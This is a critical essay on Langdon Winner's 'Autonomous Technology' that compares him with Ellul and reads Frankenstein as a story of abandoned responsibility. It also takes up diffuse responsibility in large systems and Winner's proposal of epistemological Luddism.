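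Winner's clearest example is the American college entrance examination, which was meant to measure education but began to determine what education was (pp. 234–235). Colleges want to know how well applicants have learned, so the College Board gives a four-hour examination that a computer can score. The computer can read only pencil marks in squares. Students and teachers find out what earns marks and practise that, and pupils write less because the test contains no writing. A College Board official reported that teachers were saying schools wouldn't value writing if the Board didn't require it.

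This fills the gap in Ellul's argument about choice. Ellul said that people automatically pick the most efficient method, but he didn't explain who decides what counts as a result. In the example, the measuring instrument determined this, without anyone deciding that writing was unimportant. The example also shows that people can correct an adaptation of this kind, although the cheaper measurement may later replace the correction. The College Board added an essay in 2005, made it optional in 2016 and largely dropped it in 2021.

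Winner extends the idea to large organizations (pp. 242–250). Their managers may control the markets they sell in, influence their regulators, look for new missions when the old ones end, create the needs they serve (as in Galbraith's revised sequence) or announce a crisis that only expansion can solve. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a shuttle, trips to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thinks the argument was always that the great team of people and equipment must not break up. He predicts that a society that considers such a system important will support any new purpose the system needs to survive, whatever that purpose is worth.

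The record was already mixed when Winner wrote. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent in 1975. Winner lists the supersonic airliner and the anti-ballistic missile as similar cases, but Congress had already abandoned the airliner, and it voted to close the country's only anti-missile base in 1975. We can at least count such defeats as evidence against his theory. He suggests testing it by finding out how much of the federal budget fits his model and how much fits the ordinary one, but says that doing so is not his present purpose (p. 252).

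Winner also writes that "the system" seeks a mission or discovers a crisis, though he explains that he means an aggregate that includes people who act and think. This shorthand obscures the interests of NASA's administrators and the aerospace companies, who had jobs and contracts to protect. Melman, who thought that people could be captives only of other people, would have wanted Winner to name them. The testing example is better evidence for the theory because it is much harder to find anyone who intended the result.

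Winner disagrees with Ellul most sharply about the state (pp. 252–262). Ellul reasoned that technical systems work better when they are connected. Separate electricity networks are wasteful, so engineers join them, and eventually only the state can coordinate electricity with transport, industry and everything else. Experts close to the government would then run the combined system. Winner replies that Ellul overlooks the stage before this, when there are several huge systems whose managers can resist central control and obtain laws and money from the state on their own terms. He expects power to be spread among these systems, with their managers putting pressure on the government rather than the other way around.

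That changes what technocracy means. A senator with no technical training can see that a city needs electricity and that closing a factory eliminates jobs, and will vote accordingly. Winner counts this as technocracy too, because existing technical systems have largely fixed the decision before anyone deliberates. His account is more plausible than Ellul's single hierarchy, and it leaves more room for politics, since the managers of rival systems can want different things. But Winner sometimes leaves politics little room himself. He suspects that efforts to regulate technology will merely put "a more elegant administrative facade" on arrangements that already suit the technical systems (p. 320). If every successful reform may be a facade, the reformer is in much the same position as Ellul's humanist.

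### The complaint of 2024

Nearly half a century later, in *Effective Resistance to Technology*, a talk to the Jacques Ellul Society in Chicago, Winner (2024) asked whether Ellul rules out the possibility of resistance. He still admired Ellul's diagnosis and thought its abstraction had kept it fresh, because the book names few devices that could become outdated. But he found that Ellul never advises people to abandon a particular technology or oppose one that is still being designed, and never describes an alternative. Ellul turns to Christian faith instead.

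Winner uses artificial intelligence as an illustration, since people were debating its place in offices, medicine and especially schools. He finds few if any examples in Ellul's work of how to apply his ideas to specific systems, although Ellul might seem an ideal guide. The criticism is fair, because a school deciding whether pupils may write essays with AI will get no rule from Ellul. But reading him might lead the school to ask a better question, which is what education is for. Winner observes that arguments about good education now focus more on the features of digital technologies than on the purpose of education, and this is very close to Ellul's point about ends disappearing behind means.

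The paper also compares Ellul unfavourably with Karl Marx, who supplemented *Capital* with shorter works, such as the *Communist Manifesto*, that told readers what to do. The paper gets the order wrong, since the *Manifesto* appeared in 1848 and the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, but the contrast is real. Ellul had reasons for not writing such works. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a 1979 book of interviews, he says Marx persuaded him that people have a revolutionary task in every period, but that each period must discover its own. Willem Vanderburg, who interviewed him, adds that Ellul was horrified to see Marx's total explanation of history become the basis for totalitarian regimes. That worry may well have made Ellul hesitate to publish a programme.

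Ellul has a further reply in his foreword to the American edition. Winner reports that Ellul did not deny there that individual action or an inner sphere of freedom exists, but only that they could be seen at the most general level of analysis (p. 63). Ellul also said his forecast would fail if enough people recognized the threat and resolved to assert their freedom. This is hard to reconcile with the last chapter's remark about vanity. If the foreword is his considered view, he allows for resistance but still doesn't explain how to resist.

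Ellul's later books go only a little further. In *The Technological System* (1980), he deepens the diagnosis by describing technology as blindly replacing the whole natural environment. In *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988), which Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* quotes, he calls for conscientious objection to "all the demands and obligations imposed by our society", and not just to military service. This is advice to withdraw, but it leaves open where someone who objects to everything should begin, which is what Winner wanted help with.

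Ellul's own conduct is a better answer to Winner. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against a government plan to develop the coast of Aquitaine, in south-western France, for mass tourism. Vanderburg calls Ellul above all an activist and says Ellul summed up his life's work as "Think globally and act locally." The campaign shows that someone could hold Ellul's theory and still fight a particular project, which is hard to explain if the theory leads only to resignation. It doesn't refute Winner, though, because his complaint is about the writings.

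In 1977 Winner wrote that he had deliberately avoided popular remedies, because inquiries that point to broad, easy solutions soon become "cheap merchandise" (pp. 320–321). He judged Ellul's call for defiant, self-assertive individuals trivial beside the size of the problem, along with the proposals of several other critics (p. 326). He then suggested that technologies should be intelligible to people who aren't experts, easy to alter and unlikely to make their users dependent, and that the people they affect should help to design them. He admitted that these principles sounded utopian and were "less than compelling", and put more hope in epistemological Luddism, the temporary dismantling of a system to learn what it does. Still, his principles are more usable than anything Ellul offered, since a town choosing between two water systems could ask which one its residents would be able to understand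 and change.

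## Frankenstein as a story of abandoned responsibility

Winner offers these principles near the end of a chapter called "Frankenstein's Problem". He begins the chapter by predicting that some readers will call his whole argument Frankensteinian and assume that he has fallen for an old, discredited myth about science. He replies by asking whether they mean the book or the motion picture (p. 306).

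In the films, as Winner retells them, a scientist's assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, the monster breaks out of the laboratory and kills at random, and the townspeople hunt him down. None of this comes from the novel. The films' monster is dangerous because he has a faulty part, so it hardly matters how the scientist treats him afterwards, whereas in Winner's reading of the novel this matters more than anything else.

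### Victor's flight

Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, works for nearly two years on a body made from the remains of the dead. When it opens its eyes, he runs to his bedroom. The creature finds him there, lifts the bed curtain, tries to speak and holds out a hand. Victor runs again and hides in the courtyard until morning. Winner calls this "very clearly a flight from responsibility" (p. 309). Victor runs before the creature has harmed anyone, and without telling him anything about the world he has to live in.

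Winner gets the next scene wrong. He has Victor go to a nearby town to tell his troubles to an old friend. In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor is still wandering around Ingolstadt when his friend Henry Clerval happens to step off a coach, and he tells Clerval nothing. He then goes back to his rooms, finds them empty and claps his hands for joy. This scene supports the charge of irresponsibility better than Winner's version, since Victor doesn't wonder where his creature has gone. But he also collapses that morning with a nervous fever that lasts for months. Winner omits this illness, which excuses some of Victor's delay, but not his inaction during the year of good health that follows.

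Winner believes that Victor was frightened more by his own success than by the creature's looks. Victor himself dwells on the creature's yellow skin, watery eyes and black lips. But in her introduction to the 1831 edition, the one Winner cites, Shelley recalls first imagining the scene and says of the scientist, "His success would terrify the artist." In the sentence before, she calls it frightful to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world", so anyone who reads the novel as a warning against playing God can quote her too.

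### What the creature asks for

The two next speak more than two years later, on a glacier above Chamonix. The creature has learned to talk and read by secretly watching a family in a cottage. The family are French exiles living in Germany, though Winner calls them Swiss. The creature tells Victor, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you". About a third of the novel is in the creature's own words, and Winner thinks the creature has the better case. He most wants a place among people. Since that seems impossible, Victor agrees to make him a female companion, and the creature promises that the pair will leave Europe for ever.

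Winner remarks that the companion was meant as "a technological cure" for a technological problem (p. 311). Partway through making her, Victor reflects that she has promised nothing, and that she and the creature might have children who would threaten the human race. He tears her to pieces while the creature watches. The creature later kills Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on their wedding night, and Victor dies in the Arctic while hunting the creature.

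For Winner, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is about things that people create but "not in a context of sufficient care" (p. 313). He finds this best stated in the lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* on the title page, where Adam asks God, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" The lines, which appear on the title page of the 1818 edition but not the 1831 one, support his reading because they raise the question of what a maker owes to someone who never asked to exist. He is more speculative when he suggests that Shelley was criticizing her husband Percy's admiration for Prometheus, the rebel who stole fire for mankind. Percy's play *Prometheus Unbound* came out two years after the novel, so she can't have been answering the play, although she knew his opinions well.

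According to Winner, Victor made two opposite errors (pp. 316–317). He first believed that his work would be perfect, and later that it was a disaster he could do nothing about. Both beliefs excused him from the dull work in between, such as teaching the creature to speak. This is a good account of Victor, but it contradicts Winner's earlier claim that Victor never gave up the belief that science is an unqualified blessing. Victor's last advice is to avoid ambition, even in science, although he weakens it by adding that "another may succeed".

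### How guilty is the creature?

Winner makes the creature more innocent than he is. He writes that the creature "unintentionally caused the death of a young boy" (p. 310), but at best the creature kills the boy, Victor's little brother William, in a rage and is glad of it. He seizes William hoping to bring him up as a friend, and William screams and mentions his family name. The creature replies, "you shall be my first victim", and grips his throat. He says he only meant to silence the boy, but he also says that his heart swelled with "hellish triumph" at the death.

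He then hides William's locket in the dress of a sleeping servant, Justine Moritz, so that she will take the blame, and the court has her executed. Winner never mentions Justine or the later murder of Clerval. By leaving Justine out, he misses some of the best evidence for his own reading. At the trial in Shelley's 1818 text, Victor traces both deaths to his own "curiosity and lawless devices". He is sure she is innocent but doesn't tell the court about the creature, because he expects people to think him mad. His silence is his second error, since speaking might have saved her.

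The creature doesn't excuse himself either. Standing over Victor's body, he says that he has "murdered the lovely and the helpless". But he also recalls saving a girl from drowning, and asks why nobody hates the man who shot him just afterwards. Shelley lets readers hold both Victor and the creature responsible, and Winner could have done the same without weakening his argument much.

Winner also passes over Victor's dying speech, which contains the best reply to his reading. Victor admits that he was bound to secure the creature's happiness as far as he could. But he says he had a greater duty to his own species, because more happiness and misery were at stake, and that he was right to refuse to make the creature a companion. This is a serious defence of breaking his promise to make one, but it doesn't cover the creature's first night, when the two duties didn't conflict. If Victor had stayed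 and taught the creature, he might have helped both the creature and the people it went on to kill. That might not have been enough, since nearly everyone who sees the creature recoils, but Victor was also responsible for its appearance, because he had chosen its features.

One difficulty in applying the story to machines is that Victor owes something to the creature, who can suffer, but nobody owes anything to a motorway. Winner avoids this by saying that people must think about an invention's "place in the sphere of human relationships" (p. 310), which turns a duty to the creature into a duty to everyone who has to live with him. The conflict in Victor's last speech then mostly disappears, because only people have claims.

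### Loving monsters

The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave almost the same reading a generation later in his essay "Love Your Monsters". In a passage that Autonomies reproduces, he says Victor's crime was having "abandoned the creature to itself", not hubris. Latour (2015) also accused Victor of hypocrisy for running away. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, he concluded that inventions, like children, will always go wrong somehow, and that their makers must keep looking after and improving them.

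Comparing technologies to children is of limited use, because a city that decides after ten years that an airport was a mistake can close it, while parents can't give up a child for that reason. Winner allows for this difference, since he wants people to recover the ability to say no to a technology as well as yes (p. 327).

Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answers Latour by changing the plot. Victor becomes a nervous assistant, and the real maker is his chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, who does not run away and glories in the monster. This is a problem for Winner's reading too. The physicist Edward Teller did not abandon the hydrogen bomb but championed it for decades, so devotion to an invention is evidently different from care for the people it affects. Suchman, in *Frankenstein's Problem*, a 2018 address that shares its title with Winner's chapter, likewise welcomes the idea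 of care but finds it ambivalent.

Apart from *Paradise Lost* and the laboratory scene, much in the novel supports readers who blame the research itself. *Frankenstein's Monster as Mythical Mattering* treats a certain pursuit of knowledge as the real monster. Victor says that any study which weakens a person's affections is "certainly unlawful". He stopped writing home while he was building the creature, though his father had warned him that silence would be taken as a sign that he was neglecting his other duties too. Victor had therefore been neglectful long before the creature opened its eyes. This fits Winner's reading, but it suggests that care has to begin in the laboratory, not after the work is finished.

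### A licence to forget

Winner thinks that Victor's problems "have now become those of a whole culture" (p. 313). He attributes this partly to faith in progress, such as Vice President Spiro Agnew showed in 1972 when he assured a convention of printers that there would be supersonic airliners and then "Super SST's". But he finds a deeper cause in technical activity itself. People invent things so that they can have the benefit and be done with the work. Someone who turns on a tap gets water without thinking about the reservoir, the pumps or the people who test for bacteria. In this sense, technology is a "license to forget" (p. 315). Winner grants that this arrangement, which he lives with too, has mostly served people well.

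The person at the tap, though, is more like one of Victor's neighbours than like Victor. Victor knew how his creature worked and refused to look after it, while most people never knew how the waterworks functioned and trust others to look after them. Their ignorance becomes neglect only if they had a duty to pay attention, and Winner thinks that as citizens they did. He says that modern societies suffer from "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" (p. 324). People could choose their technologies but sleepwalk through the choice, as if the American founders had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787 and woken up with a constitution. After the dot-com crash, he said in a Jung Page interview, *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters*, that "sleeprunning" might be a better word.

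### When there is no Victor

Victor made the creature by himself, and he could have gone back upstairs to it. In a large system, thousands of people share the knowledge and power that he alone had. Winner describes the consequences at the end of his previous chapter (pp. 301–305). A presidential panel that studied the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not find out where officials had made important decisions, or whom to praise or blame for them.

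At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Adolf Eichmann argued that he had been a "small cog" whose job was to make the trains run efficiently. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar plea after American soldiers massacred civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, calling him a cipher in the army's machine and a scapegoat for his superiors. The superiors replied that they couldn't know everything that happened in the field. Under these arguments, Winner writes, "everyone is safe except the victims" (p. 302), because Calley was too close to the killing to be at fault and the generals were too far away.

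The courts did not accept this. Israel hanged Eichmann in 1962, and an American court-martial convicted Calley of murder in 1971. People who plead that they were cogs may be lying or mistaken, as Speer's case showed. But a court can convict one man and leave the rest of the chain of command as it was. The military courts convicted nobody else for My Lai, and Calley spent only about three years in custody, most of it under house arrest.

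Winner suspects that such systems remove restraint as well as blame. He quotes a study of the air war in Indochina that describes an operator in an air-conditioned trailer, hundreds of miles from the fighting, reading signals from sensors that can't tell a school bus from a truck full of arms. A retired general had noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to call for enormous firepower. This is one man's impression, and Winner admits he knows of no rigorous research on the question.

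The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave a more respectable reason for limiting responsibility. A. L. Samuel, a fellow researcher, had argued that reliable computers do only what people instruct them to. Minsky replied that a programmer may still lack full knowledge of what a program will do, "and therefore full responsibility and credit" for it. Winner asks who would then answer for a program that developed "a lethal edge" (p. 304).

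Minsky's inference that people aren't fully responsible for what they can't predict is doubtful. Someone who sets fire to dry grass can't predict where the flames will go, and we still blame that person for lighting them. Victor reasons the same way when he destroys the companion, partly because he doesn't know what her character will be. Minsky denied only *full* responsibility, so he might have agreed. But if enough people each have a small share of responsibility, none of them may feel obliged to do anything. Winner therefore doubts that ethics courses for engineers will achieve much if their employers then make responsible conduct impossible.

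Winner also describes officials who arrange not to receive bad news so that they can later say truthfully that they did not know. They resemble Victor more than Calley does, and their example weakens the claim that nobody is responsible, because somebody made the arrangement.

### Technology as legislation

Winner answers by treating technology as a political matter. Most critics, he says, ask what risks a technology brings, what it costs and who should bear the cost (pp. 317–319). They ask, for example, what the public would pay for clean rivers, and they conclude that technology needs legislation. He prefers a smaller and more scattered group of critics, who have seen that technology "in a true sense *is* legislation" (p. 323). For example, when planners spread a city's homes, shops and offices along motorways, nearly everyone there has to own a car, even though no law requires it.

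Legislators propose a law in public, opponents speak against it, and a later parliament can repeal it. None of this has to happen with a motorway network. Comparing technology to legislation also helps with the problem of the missing maker. A parliament can repeal a bad law without finding out whose fault it was, and citizens could take charge of a transport system in the same way. Blame for the past would remain a separate matter, and Melman could still insist on naming the people at the top.

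Winner pushes the idea too far when he says that the fact that people use a technology "far outweighs" how they use it (p. 320). In the 1970s the United States began removing lead from petrol through ordinary regulation, of the kind he thought superficial, and the amount of lead in Americans' blood fell steeply even though they kept driving.

### A month without cars

Winner argues that people must find out what their present technologies are doing to them before they can choose better ones. He thinks the counterculture of the 1960s skipped this step. It changed its clothes and music but left the technical systems alone, and managers soon adopted its bell-bottoms (pp. 328–329). He starts from the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg's claim that people can tear down or modify technology "at will". Winner calls this "almost pure fantasy", but proposes acting on it for a while to learn something.

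Winner proposes epistemological Luddism, which Bennett, in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, calls the book's "radical proposal". Winner says that the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work (p. 331). He wants to revive these questions without breaking machines.

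Winner suggests the car, the television and the telephone for a first trial and lists the steps (pp. 331–332), though he doesn't work through a case. Suppose the residents of a street agree to leave their cars parked for a month. They write down each journey they miss and how they feel about missing it, and Winner expects those feelings to resemble an addict's withdrawal. One resident finds that she can easily walk to work, so driving there was only a habit. Another finds that the only supermarket lies across a road with no pavement, which is a fault in the town's planning. A third finds that his mother sees nobody unless he drives to her, so the car meets a real need. At the end of the month, the residents decide together whether to go back to driving as before. They may share a few cars and ask the council for a crossing.

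A household can learn a good deal by giving up television on its own, but giving up the telephone would need a larger group, because someone who does it alone mostly learns that everyone else still expects a call.

In a 2021 response to a prize lecture by Winner, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann likes the method's modesty, because it offers small tests that might "jolt us sleepwalkers" rather than a grand design for society. He quotes an interview in which Winner described having his students go a week without some technology they relied on and write down what happened. Nordmann also counts striking images as such tests, for example a whale seen beside a nuclear reactor, and describes the coronavirus pandemic as the same experiment on a huge scale. An image is easy to produce, but viewers have to imagine the results themselves, so it can't surprise them as a month without a car can. The pandemic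 did surprise people, but nobody had agreed to it, and many were too ill or too busy to study the results.

The trials are a reasonable cure for forgetting. They also make somebody responsible, since the people who agreed to one have to decide what to do afterwards. But they don't provide lasting care. If Victor had come back for a week, taken notes and left again, he would still have abandoned the creature. Students can decide only about their own telephones, not the network. The method would also have been useless against Eichmann, because he already knew where his trains were going.

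In the version Winner thought most significant, people would take no direct action but would refuse to repair technical systems as they broke down (p. 333). He names freeways, suburbs, and centralized water, power and sewers, and recommends letting "dying artifice die". Two pages earlier he had ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety, yet failing sewers would endanger both. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his reading of the novel as a story of abandoned responsibility. In her introduction, Shelley says the scientist would run from his work and hope that, "left to itself", its spark of life would fade. A town with a failing water system would do better to keep the system running while trying out a replacement.
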